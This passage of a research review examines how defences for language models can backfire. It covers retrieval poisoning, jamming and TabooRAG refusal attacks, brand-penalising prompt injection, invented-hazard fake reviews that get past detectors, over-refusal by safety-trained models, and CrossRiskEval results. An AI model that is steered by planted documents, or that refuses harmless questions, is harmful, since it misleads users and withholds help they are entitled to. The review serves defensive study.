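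A more capable guardrail may not solve the problem of long reasoning either. Zhou and colleagues argue that better models follow the planted checklist more faithfully, although their results vary. In the web test, the attack made checks take about 28 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, but only about 7 times as long with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

People can review rejected requests and restore service when a filter is wrong. A reviewer would see at once that an altered holiday photo doesn't show a violent crime. Frichette also recommends an alert when refusals suddenly increase, and a simpler backup process for when the model stops responding. But review takes time, and staff may have to read private messages or look at private pictures. An attacker who causes thousands of false alarms can also overwhelm the reviewers.

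The analysis behind a privacy guarantee has to start with the original data and include every step that depends on it. If one record can affect 256 others before training, the formula above gives an overall budget of 1 only if the training step uses a budget of 1/256, which requires far more noise and makes the model less accurate. Developers could reduce the noise needed by limiting how many records a duplicate check can remove because of any one record, but more repeated records would then remain in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues regard combining such filters with a meaningful guarantee as an unsolved problem.

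## How can attackers use a model's caution against its users?

An attacker can provoke false alarms in the model itself, as well as in the filters around it. A model may refuse a question, distrust a product or avoid a company because of alarming text it has just read. Three studies from 2026 show how outsiders can exploit these reactions by publishing text where a model will find it. All three link the weakness to safety training, but none compares a model with a less safety-trained version of the same model.

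### Who can write what a model reads

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model, E, turns every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question Q, the system calculates

sim(E(Q), E(d))

for each document d in its database, where sim measures how similar two lists are. It then gives the language model the question and the k most similar documents, often five. Research agents work in much the same way, but search the web and usually run many searches for one question.

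An attacker therefore only needs to get a document into the database or onto a web page. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) gives the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

Although the web is large, an attacker can reach a research agent through a few pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, and the agents retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. The researchers then simulated an attack by adding text to the search result for one page, leaving the real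 page unchanged. Adding as few as 13 words put the attacker's chosen name into 38% to 51% of the reports for which the search returned that page. After an early version of the study became public, a forum about medical supplements recognized that it was a target of such manipulation and changed its moderation.

### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Shafran and colleagues planted one document per question to stop a model from answering it, an attack they call jamming. It worked on about half of the questions that six small open models could otherwise answer. Models that scored higher on a safety benchmark were also easier to jam. However, many of the jammed models may not have been reacting to danger. The attack worked about equally well whether the researchers aimed for a safety refusal (51% on average) or for "I don't know" (50%), and their search for a suitable document stopped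 as soon as the model said "I don't know," whichever response they were aiming for.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* used safety refusals more directly, by planting text that told the model to respond to a plainly harmful request instead of the user's question. GPT-4 then refused 79% of the questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts to answer. In a later test on the same dataset, the attack worked on only 5% of questions with GPT-5.2. Newer models seem to ignore the planted request, so better resistance to injected commands has probably made this kind of attack harder.

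That later test comes from *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TabooRAG, an attack that doesn't use commands. The planted document makes an innocent question look risky to answer. If the question asks for someone's name, for example, the document might describe an invented court order that protects the person's identity. The attacker writes the document with a language model and tests it on a private imitation of a RAG system, so they never need to query the real target. If the document ranks too low or the imitation system still answers, the attacker revises the document.

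Li and colleagues tested nine models with 200 questions from each of three datasets, leaving out questions a model couldn't answer without an attack. The attack succeeded 66.2% of the time on average. Screening new documents with Prompt Guard, a classifier for injected commands, reduced this only to 62.1%. These are the results for GPT-5.2 without screening:

| Dataset | System retrieved the document | Model didn't answer | Share of retrievals that worked |
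|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 70.6% | 68.5% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. When GPT-5.2 was given the document, it almost always failed to answer. Adding every document that contained the right answer made little difference on Natural Questions, where the attack still succeeded 77.8% of the time. To check whether "I don't know" answers were really refusals, Li and colleagues removed the instruction to use that phrase, and the model then refused openly in 206 of 212 cases.

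The attack also transferred well between models. Documents developed against Llama-3-8B worked 83.3% of the time on GPT-5.2, slightly more often than on Llama-3-8B itself. Shafran and colleagues' documents had worked on at most 19% of questions when transferred between small models. None of the six defenses that Li and colleagues tried helped consistently. Rewording the user's question produced the largest reduction in attack success, from 68.5% to 43.8% on MS MARCO, but hardly changed the results on the other two datasets.

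### Is safety training responsible for the refusals?

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to "alignment homogeneity," meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar content. In five open models, the planted documents moved internal activity toward refusal. The attack also tended to succeed on the same questions across models. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Results from other model families also helped predict which questions would fail on a given model.

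This shows that the models react alike but doesn't explain why. Some of the documents may be more convincing than others. A model without safety training might also withhold a name after reading that a court had ordered it kept secret, as a person might. All nine models had safety training, so there was no model without it to compare them with.

One of their robustness tests comes closer to a comparison with and without a defense. They ran the attack with two sets of instructions for the RAG system, one general and one focused on safety. With the safety instructions, the attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 60.5% to 81.0%, a difference too large to be chance. But the rate fell for three of the nine models and stayed the same for one, and the average rose only from 65.0% to 68.7%. A defensive prompt can apparently make some models easier to silence, although the two sets of instructions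 may have differed in other ways too.

There is better evidence that safety training causes over-refusal when nobody is attacking. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a small reasoning model refused 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts, while two safety-trained versions of it refused 41.2% and 36.4%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests this happens because harmful training requests also contain harmless words and phrases, and a model can learn to refuse when it sees those. An attacker might well find it easier to make such a model refuse by planting a document, but neither study tested this.

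The tendency varies greatly between models. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave two models harmless questions along with retrieved texts, many of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused only 4.7%. When the researchers steered Llama's activations away from refusal, using a direction calculated much like the refusal direction described earlier, its refusals fell to 4.3%. Because this method suppresses refusal directly, the result doesn't show whether safety training caused the tendency.

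### Turning distrust against a competitor

Users can see a refusal, but Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, found a less visible effect in product recommendations. Paeng gave seven models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked each model to recommend two products. Four of the documents were about an Edifier product, and Paeng inserted text into one of them telling the model to recommend that product. A second version of the altered document also included exaggerated praise and was three times as long. The table shows how often the models recommended the Edifier product.

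| Model | Original documents | Injected command | Command, praise and extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |

The command made GPT-4o-mini recommend the product more often, and three newer GPT models also recommended it more often after the changes. But the command made Sonnet and Opus recommend the product less often. Praise without a command made both models recommend it more often, so the praise can't explain the drop. A competitor could exploit this by planting a clumsy command in a page about a rival's product, perhaps in a comment.

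Paeng argues that the models penalized the whole brand, not just the altered document. To test this, Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand, leaving three documents about the Edifier product. Opus then recommended the Edifier product 28% of the time, compared with 8% when the fourth document contained the command. With 50 trials each, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so the command probably hurt the product more than removing the document did. For Sonnet both figures were 8%, which suggests that the model disregarded the altered document.

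The evidence from other brands is also mixed. With all the changes combined, the share of Opus's responses recommending an Apple product fell from 76% to 42%. The share recommending a Samsung product fell from 34% to 20%, but that could be chance. Sonnet's results for Apple and Samsung didn't change significantly, and Haiku recommended all three brands more often. When Paeng put the command in an Apple document, recommendations of the Edifier product didn't change significantly, so the models hadn't stopped relying on the documents in general.

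The models never refused to make a recommendation, and an ordinary user would have no sign that anything was wrong. Asking Opus to check each document for injected commands didn't help. It detected the command every time, and in 96% of trials it wrote in its reasoning that it would judge the product fairly, yet it recommended the product only 4% of the time. Telling the models to compare specifications such as battery life and price helped most. It raised the recommendation rate to 36% for Opus and 22% for Sonnet, still below the original figures.

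Paeng suggests that safety training makes the models treat a brand as less trustworthy, but calls this mechanism hypothetical. The GPT models also had safety training, and Haiku had the same general kind as Sonnet and Opus but showed no such effect. Paeng can't separate the influence of a model's size from that of its training. The training against prompt injection discussed earlier is meant to make a model act as if the injected command weren't there. A model that did so would have kept recommending the product at the original rate, so resisting injected commands doesn't require lowering that rate.

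### Invented hazards in reviews

An attacker can also use a model's caution to steer customers to a particular company. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted reviews that described an invented danger at legitimate companies and recommended the attacker's company instead. The reviews contained no instructions to the model. The main test covered ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centers and taxis, with 50 requests for each. A quarter of the reviews on each page were fake. An attack succeeded if the agent made the attacker's company its main or only recommendation.

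Zendel and colleagues compared these reviews with ordinary instruction injection and with two other kinds of fake review. They also measured how many of the planted texts got past two commercial detectors.

| Planted text | Success without a detector | With ProtectAI's detector | With Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hazard | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Instruction to the model | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
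| Complaint of unethical conduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Praise for the attacker's company only | 6.8% | not tested | not tested |

Invented hazards worked almost as often as instructions when there was no detector, but 1.7 to 4.4 times as often as instructions when there was one, because the detectors look for commands. ProtectAI's detector let through all of the hazard reviews and 54% of the instructions, while Lakera Guard let through 78% of the hazard reviews and 16% of the instructions.

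Zendel and colleagues calculated the figures with detectors by multiplying the success rate by the share of texts that passed, rather than by running separate attacks. This assumes that each attack depends on a single text, but their pages contained many. In another of their tests, four fake reviews on a page of 120 worked about as well as 32. If a few instructions that get past the detectors are also enough, the real advantage of invented hazards could be much smaller than 4.4 times.

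The attack also worked on four browser agents that read a live test page, with 20 trials of each attack per agent. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's company every time after reading about the hazard, and 20% of the time after reading an instruction. The hazard worked 60% of the time on Perplexity's Comet and 20% of the time on OpenAI's Codex browser, while instructions never worked on either. Brave's assistant chose the company every time with both attacks. When a retrieval system selected which pages the model read, the attack succeeded between 1% and 57% of the time, depending mainly on how often the system retrieved a page with fake reviews.

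Zendel and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from the safety framing, since a complaint about ethics worked only slightly better than simple praise. However, they also tested reviews that mentioned no danger, some with invented official endorsements and others with detailed comparisons of the companies' services.

| Model | Invented hazard | Detailed comparison | False endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
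| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |

On five of the six models, at least one of the attacks without a hazard worked better than the attack that invented one. Detailed reviews of many kinds seem to mislead those models, so exploiting their caution is only one way to do it. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the hardest to mislead overall, and invented hazards worked on it more than twice as often as any other attack. That fits the idea that a model's concern about harm can override its skepticism, but the evidence comes from a single model.

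Caution affected how the agents reached their choices. In 97% to 99% of successful hazard attacks on four models, and 70% to 75% on the other two, the agent ruled out a legitimate company as unsafe. With detailed comparisons, the figure was at most 28%. A language model labeled how the agents made their decisions, and its labels agreed only moderately with a human's.

All three studies show attackers exploiting cautious behavior, but none establishes that a defense such as safety training raised the risk. People avoid companies with reports of serious accidents, and a model could learn the same habit from ordinary text. Zendel and colleagues leave open which stage of training produces the behavior and suggest testing copies of a model saved at different stages.

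### Requiring corroboration

The surest protection is to keep text by unknown users away from the model, but Zhang and colleagues found that this made research reports worse. Zendel and colleagues instead instructed the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts making it are very similar in wording, timing or story. The agent can mention an unverified claim, but it can't rule out a company on safety grounds without independent support.

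They tested the rule on three models and three kinds of travel service, with 450 answers in each condition. Attack success fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained the most vulnerable at 8.7%, while Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were at 1.3% or less. The share of answers in which the agent ruled out a legitimate company fell from 90.9% to 4.0%. The added text also warned that online content might be coordinated or promotional. The researchers didn't test that warning separately, so it may account for part of the improvement.

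The attacker in this test didn't adapt to the rule. A real attacker could post the same invented hazard on several sites, from different accounts and with different wording. The rule also covers only safety claims, so an attacker could switch to false endorsements or detailed comparisons, which worked as well or better on most of the models. Zendel and colleagues didn't test the rule against either.

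The rule is also likely to delay genuine warnings, since the first customer to discover a danger has nobody to back them up. Suppose p is the chance that a lone warning is true, H is the harm of using a dangerous company, and C is the cost of wrongly avoiding a safe one. Heeding the warning is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If H is 100 times C, an agent should act on a single warning even if only one in 50 such warnings is true. Many fake reviews would lower p, and an attacker whose own company is dangerous would raise C, so no fixed rule suits every case. The agent could pass on the warning, say that it is unconfirmed, and let the user decide. In the tests, agents with the rule still noted the hazard 98.4% of the time. However, when a model provided its reasoning separately, the scoring looked for the note there, so users may not always have seen it.

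Several true reports can also fail the rule's test. If a tour boat catches fire, its passengers may all post similar accounts on the same day, and the agent could mistake them for a coordinated attack. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that genuine warnings from a single source would have to wait for confirmation, but they haven't measured how often the rule would send someone to a dangerous company.

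## How often does a defense raise a risk it was not built for?

Most studies so far looked for one kind of side effect, and a study that finds none is less likely to be published. To learn how common side effects are, researchers have to test many defenses against many risks, including pairs nobody suspects. The broadest attempt is CrossRiskEval, the method behind the risk vector introduced earlier. In its tests, defenses changed other risks in 77.1% of comparisons and usually made them worse, but many of those risks involve no attacker.

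### What CrossRiskEval measures

Meng and colleagues compared 32 defended models with their undefended versions. They made 18 of the defended models themselves by applying six defenses to each of three small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each kind of target risk had two defenses:

- Harmful content: DPO, a form of preference training, and Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to unlearn harmful answers
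- Social bias: Unbias, another unlearning method, and Task Vector, which subtracts an unwanted tendency directly from the model's weights
- Privacy: NPO and RMU, two of the unlearning methods described earlier

The developers of various defenses had already released the other 14, which have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The study left out filters because its subject was changes inside the model. It scored each model on nine risks.

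| Category | Score | What counts as risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Offensive wording in replies to jailbreak prompts |
| Safety | Misuse | Failing to refuse harmful requests |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Failing to tell stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotyped statements |
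| Fairness | Bias query | Failing to refuse questions that assume a stereotype |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy violations differently from people |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Failing to refuse requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Revealing real email addresses |

Of these measures, only privacy leakage counts how often an attack extracts something from the model. The attacker gives the model a name from a public collection of Enron emails, sometimes with a few real names and addresses as examples, and asks for the address. A model that agrees with stereotypes can harm people without being attacked. Exaggerated safety is over-refusal, which makes the model less useful, and privacy agreement resembles an opinion survey.

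Meng and colleagues scored each defense on the six risks outside its own category, which makes 192 comparisons. They set aside 26 in which the risk started at 5% or less and changed by less than five points, leaving 166. For each one they calculated the relative change rate:

RCR = (mean score after − mean score before) / mean score before × 100%.

For example, Safe Unlearning raised the privacy leakage score of a released Mistral model from 33.8% to 54.1%, so the RCR is 20.3 / 33.8, or about 60%. The RCR can be very large when the starting score is low. On Gemma, the same defense raised the privacy query score from 2.4% to 31.2%, an RCR of over 1,200%.

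They ran every model five times, using the same prompts and random seeds before and after the defense, and applied a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between matching runs is large compared with how much the differences vary. A significant increase in risk counts as a conflict and a significant decrease as a synergy. Any other result is inconclusive, and the defense may still have had an effect.

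| Defended models | Comparisons | Conflict | Synergy | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 made for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Defenses raised another risk in half of the comparisons and lowered one in about 27%. Chance alone would produce only about eight significant results in 166 tests.

The t-test only accounts for the randomness in generating a model's answers. A significant result shows that the same two models would probably differ again on the same prompts, but not that they would differ on other prompts or that training the defense again would have the same effect. Several of the released models scored the same to three decimal places in all five runs, so even a tiny difference would pass the test. A change can also count as a conflict when it is too small to matter, as when RMU raised the share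 of stereotypes that Llama-3.1-8B agreed with from 41.5% to 42.4%.

### Which defenses raised which risks

In the 18 models made for the study, the results depended heavily on which risk the defense targeted. Defenses against bias raised other risks in 22 comparisons and lowered them in 8. Defenses against harmful content raised other risks in 9 comparisons and lowered them in 17, while privacy defenses raised them in 11 and lowered them in 12. Bias defenses raised a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons, but privacy defenses raised a fairness risk in only 5 of 15.

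A defense's side effects can't be predicted from its target risk alone. NPO and RMU both target privacy, but on Llama-3.2-1B, NPO raised the misuse score by 35% while RMU lowered it by 8%. The same defense can also have opposite effects on different models. DPO moved Llama-3.2-1B's judgments about privacy further from people's, but brought those of the other two models slightly closer.

About 70 of the 166 comparisons concern fairness or exaggerated safety, and only 21 measure privacy leakage. The leakage score rose in 14 of these 21, fell in six and stayed the same in one, although some of the changes were not significant. DPO reduced leakage in all three small models, while Safe Unlearning increased it in two and barely changed it in the third.

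Testers who only asked for private information directly would miss some of these increases. The Mistral model with Safe Unlearning refused every direct request, as it had before the defense, but it gave correct email addresses far more often. On Llama-3.2-1B, the defense cut the privacy query score from 5.0% to 3.4% while leakage rose from 20.0% to 22.6%. This second example is weaker because the rise is smaller than the typical variation between runs of either model. An increase in leakage may also overstate how much a model reveals from memory, because company email addresses often follow a pattern and a model that has seen a few examples could guess some of them.

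Any further training, not only a defense, might change a model's other risks. Meng and colleagues tested this for four of the increases by training the same base models on school mathematics instead, with the same number of steps and other settings.

| Model and defense | Risk | Change with defense | Change with mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
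| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Further training alone could explain about a third of the increase in two cases and none of it in the other two. A general loss of ability is also unlikely to explain the increases, since no defense lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by more than 2.4 points. But the misuse score counts every reply that isn't a refusal, so it would rise if unlearning made some replies vague or garbled, even though an attacker would gain nothing from them.

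### Neurons that affect two risks in opposite ways

Meng and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models in seven cases. They studied neurons, the individual units within a model's layers, in four steps:

1. For each risk, they chose a word that signals it, such as "Yes" for privacy agreement or "Sure" for misuse. They ranked the neurons by their influence on the probability of that word and kept between 0.3% and 2.2% of them.
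2. They took the neurons that ranked highly for both the target risk and the affected risk, and turned each one's activity up and down. If more activity made one risk worse and the other better, they called the neuron conflict-entangled. Each case had between 30 and 185 of these.
3. They measured how much the defense had changed the activity of these neurons. It had changed more than that of similar neurons in the same layers.
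4. They ran the defended model again, but reset the activity of the chosen neurons to its value in the undefended model, at the last position of the prompt.

The last step is the restoration experiment. If P_B is the probability of the signal word in the undefended model, P_D in the defended model and P_R after restoration, the share of the change that restoration reversed is

(P_D − P_R) / (P_D − P_B).

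On Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias raised the probability of "Yes" on the privacy questions from 14.2% to 55.2%. Restoring 52 neurons lowered it to 42.7%, reversing 30.5% of the increase. In the five cases where a risk rose, restoring neurons reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. Restoring the same number of similar neurons that had not ranked highly for either risk had almost no effect.

Based on this, Meng and colleagues proposed a way to prevent the damage, called Conflict-Aware Freezing. During defense training, the weights leading into and out of the conflict-entangled neurons stay fixed while the rest of the model changes as usual. Training continues until the defense reduces its target risk enough to meet the original standard.

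| Model and defense | Risk | Undefended | Defended | Defended, neurons frozen | Increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196.4% |
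| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100.0% |

The 196% means the risk ended up below its original level, so freezing must have done more in that case than prevent the defense from causing harm. The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the defense had raised that score by less than one point.

The seven cases show that a defense can raise another risk partly by changing a small group of neurons. They don't show how many of the 83 increases happened this way, because Meng and colleagues selected the cases and the analysis required too many resources to repeat for every comparison. None of the seven concerns privacy leakage, and misuse is the only affected risk in the table that an attacker would have an obvious reason to exploit. The freezing results also lack a comparison with freezing other neurons, and they cover only one affected risk per case, so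 freezing might have raised another risk. A developer also has to know which risk a defense will raise before choosing which neurons to freeze, so the method can't protect against a side effect that nobody has tested for.

### When a jailbreak defense increases harmful answers

A defense against elaborate jailbreaks can make a model more likely to answer a plainly harmful request. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak defenses on six open models. The defenses check or rewrite the user's prompt, add instructions or examples, or review the answer, all without retraining the model. For six of the defenses, the table shows how often each model failed to refuse unsafe requests that used no jailbreak.

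| Defense | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Self-paraphrasing | 24.1% | 21.0% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 19.1% |
| Retokenization | 33.2% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| Goal prioritization | 7.5% | 11.5% | 25.6% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| Intention analysis | 11.6% | 15.0% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
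| Perplexity filter | 18.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 27.5% | 28.0% | 14.0% |
| Self-Defend | 8.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The study covers 65 combinations of defense and model, across 11 defenses. In 22 of them, the defended model accepted more unsafe requests than the undefended one, but most of these increases are only a few percentage points. The paper reports 250 requests, but its percentages fit about 200. Assuming 200 requests, only five of the 22 increases are larger than two standard errors: three on Llama, retokenization on DeepSeek and self-paraphrasing on Gemma. About 14 of the decreases are that large, including all six for Self-Defend.

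Self-paraphrasing has the model reword each prompt before answering it. The method targets attacks that add optimized text to a request, often a string of apparent nonsense that works only if every character is right. Rewording destroys the string. A plainly worded request contains no such string, and Zhang and colleagues point out that paraphrasing often preserves the harmful intent. That explains why the defense doesn't help, but not why Llama accepted four times as many requests. A likely reason is that refusal training ties refusal partly to certain words and phrases, which rewording can also remove. Some jailbreaks work this way, for example by putting a request in the past tense, and self-paraphrasing may have the same effect. Retokenization, which splits words into unusual pieces, could hide those words and phrases too.

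The scoring may exaggerate the increase because GPT-4o-mini classified replies by whether they were refusals, not whether they gave harmful help. If the tested model softened a request while rewording it and then answered the milder version, the reply would count as a failure.

Goal prioritization must have a different problem, because it leaves the request unchanged and adds long instructions to put safety before helpfulness. The instructions made DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi considerably safer. On Llama, they raised acceptance of unsafe requests from 7.5% to 25.6% and cut accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to 8%. Qwen accepted slightly more unsafe requests, though that could be chance, and its mathematics accuracy fell from 80% to 2%. Mistral, which became safer, lost only seven points in mathematics. The instructions may have disrupted Llama and Qwen so badly that the models stopped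 following them, but mathematics scores for three models are too little evidence to show this.

Self-Defend, in which the model examines a request before answering, was by far the best at blocking unsafe requests. It also made Mistral fully refuse 80.8% of a set of harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%. A developer who used the table above to choose a defense would see the improved blocking but not the increase in these refusals.

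### Larger tests of jailbreaks

*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is one of two larger projects that tested many jailbreaks against many defenses. Its main comparison tests 19 attacks against 29 defenses on one model, Vicuna-7B, which gives 551 combinations. That comparison has no undefended baseline, but another part of the study reports how often each attack succeeded against the same model without a defense. Compared with those rates, attacks succeeded less often in 540 combinations, equally often in 11 and more often in none.

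This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues because the two studies tested different things. All 19 attacks in *TeleAI-Safety* are jailbreaks, which the defenses are meant to stop. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of all of them, including a drop from 58% to 32% for an attack that adds optimized text. *TeleAI-Safety* did not test plain requests, for which paraphrasing made Llama less safe.

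The absence of any increases is also suspicious. If a defense makes no difference to an attack, the measured rate should be above the baseline about half the time by chance. With 551 combinations and several weak defenses, at least a few rates should have come out higher. The software's example settings load stored attack prompts instead of creating new ones for each defense. If the tests worked this way, the defended models faced attacks that suited the undefended one, which would hide increases.

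The choice of judge adds uncertainty. Chen and colleagues had 19 automated judges score the same replies to one attack on the undefended model, and the measured success rate ranged from 2% to 98%. The baseline rates are averages over these judges. Unless the same mix of judges scored the defended models, a difference from the baseline could be due to the judges as much as the defense.

PandaGuard, from Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), covers far more models. It tested 19 attacks and nine defenses on 49 models, including commercial ones, with an undefended baseline. Every defense lowered the attacks' average success rate, and defenses overall cut it by a third to a half. But the average can fall even if a defense makes some attacks more successful on some models. Shen and colleagues have released their full results, so other researchers could count those cases.

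Such a count would still have limits. PandaGuard used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to generate the attacks that need a helper model, so that every target faced similar prompts. But as in *TeleAI-Safety*, the attacker couldn't adapt to each defense. PandaGuard also counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the reply the maximum score of 10, so a defense that turned many refusals into partly harmful answers could appear to have no effect.

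### Why these figures don't describe deployed systems

The overall percentage in CrossRiskEval depends on which defenses the researchers included. The 166 comparisons are not a random sample of defenses in use, so they don't show that half of all deployed defenses raise some other risk. In the controlled tests, defenses against harmful content lowered other risks almost twice as often as they raised them, while bias defenses raised other risks almost three times as often as they lowered them.

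The result depends just as much on which risks are tested. A defense tested on six other risks is more likely to show an increase in at least one than a defense tested on two. In CrossRiskEval, 29 of the 32 defended models had at least one significant increase, which is much more alarming than the 50% figure but comes from the same results. The comparisons also overlap, because four of the released models share one undefended baseline. An unusual score for that baseline would affect the results for all four.

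Commercial systems differ from these test models in ways that could raise or lower the rate. They are usually much larger, and their developers combine several kinds of safety training with filters and other checks. One defense might cancel another's side effect or add to it, but CrossRiskEval tested each defense separately. PandaGuard included commercial models but measured only jailbreaks, so it can't show whether a jailbreak defense made private data easier to extract.

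Even a reliable count of affected systems would not show how much harm the side effects cause. For example, CrossRiskEval gives a one-point rise in agreement with stereotypes the same weight as a 20-point rise in leaked email addresses.

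## Why does protection against one attack weaken protection against another?

The strongest explanation comes from simple classifiers, where researchers have proved that resistance to one kind of attack can rule out resistance to another. The evidence for language models is mostly experimental and points to several different causes.

### A proof for two kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider two attackers who alter a classifier's input under different limits. The first may change every number in the input, but each only slightly. The second has a total budget and can spend all of it on one large change. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, the limits are

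first attacker (ℓ∞): the largest |δᵢ| ≤ ε
second attacker (ℓ1): the sum of all |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

with a separate ε for each attacker.

The proof uses artificial data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all d weak features predicts it well.

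Suppose the first attacker can change each feature by up to 2η and the second has a total budget of 2. The theorem is that for every possible classifier,

(error against the first attacker + error against the second) / 2 ≥ 50%.

A classifier that ignores the input and always answers +1 does just as well.

In the proof, when the correct label is +1, the first attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature. The weak features now look like those of a −1 example, while the strong feature still points to +1. When the correct label is −1, the second attacker flips the strong feature so that it points to +1, while the weak features still point to −1. The two attacks produce inputs with exactly the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so every answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the labels swapped, so the classifier's accuracies against the two attacks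 can't add up to more than 100%.

For example, let d be 10,000, α be 2 and p₀ be 97.7%. Then η is 0.02, and the first attacker can change each feature by 0.04. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers against the best attack that each limit allows.

| Features the classifier uses | Normal inputs | Many small changes | One large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, weighted for the best accuracy on normal inputs | 99.5% | 13% | 84% |
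| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A change of 2 can flip a strong feature with a value of 1, but a change of 0.04 can't. The weak features add up to about 200 in a typical +1 example. One change of 2 hardly affects that sum, but 10,000 changes of 0.04 reduce it by 400.

The first row can serve as the undefended baseline. If a developer defends this classifier against small changes by using only the strong feature, its accuracy against one large change falls from 84% to zero. The theorem only rules out a classifier that does well against both attackers, so it doesn't guarantee that every defense makes a model more vulnerable to another attack.

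The result also depends on how much each attacker can change the input. For a first attacker who can change each feature by only 1.5η and a second with a budget of 3, Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that is wrong at most 35% of the time, even when an attacker can choose the better of the two attacks for each input. But an attacker who combines part of each budget can erase all information about the label, which brings every classifier's error rate back to 50%.

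They prove a similar result for small changes paired with shifts and rotations of an image, which they model as moving the strong feature to one of several positions. With 49 positions, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against small changes, and another can do so against shifts. But any single classifier has an error of at least roughly 42.5%, averaged over the two attacks.

### Losses in real image classifiers

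Real images are much more complicated than this artificial data, so Tramèr and Boneh also trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

| Adversarial training | MNIST, small changes | MNIST, limited total change | CIFAR-10, small changes | CIFAR-10, limited total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against small changes | 91.1% | 12.1% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
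| Against limited total change | 0.0% | 78.5% | 53.4% | 66.2% |
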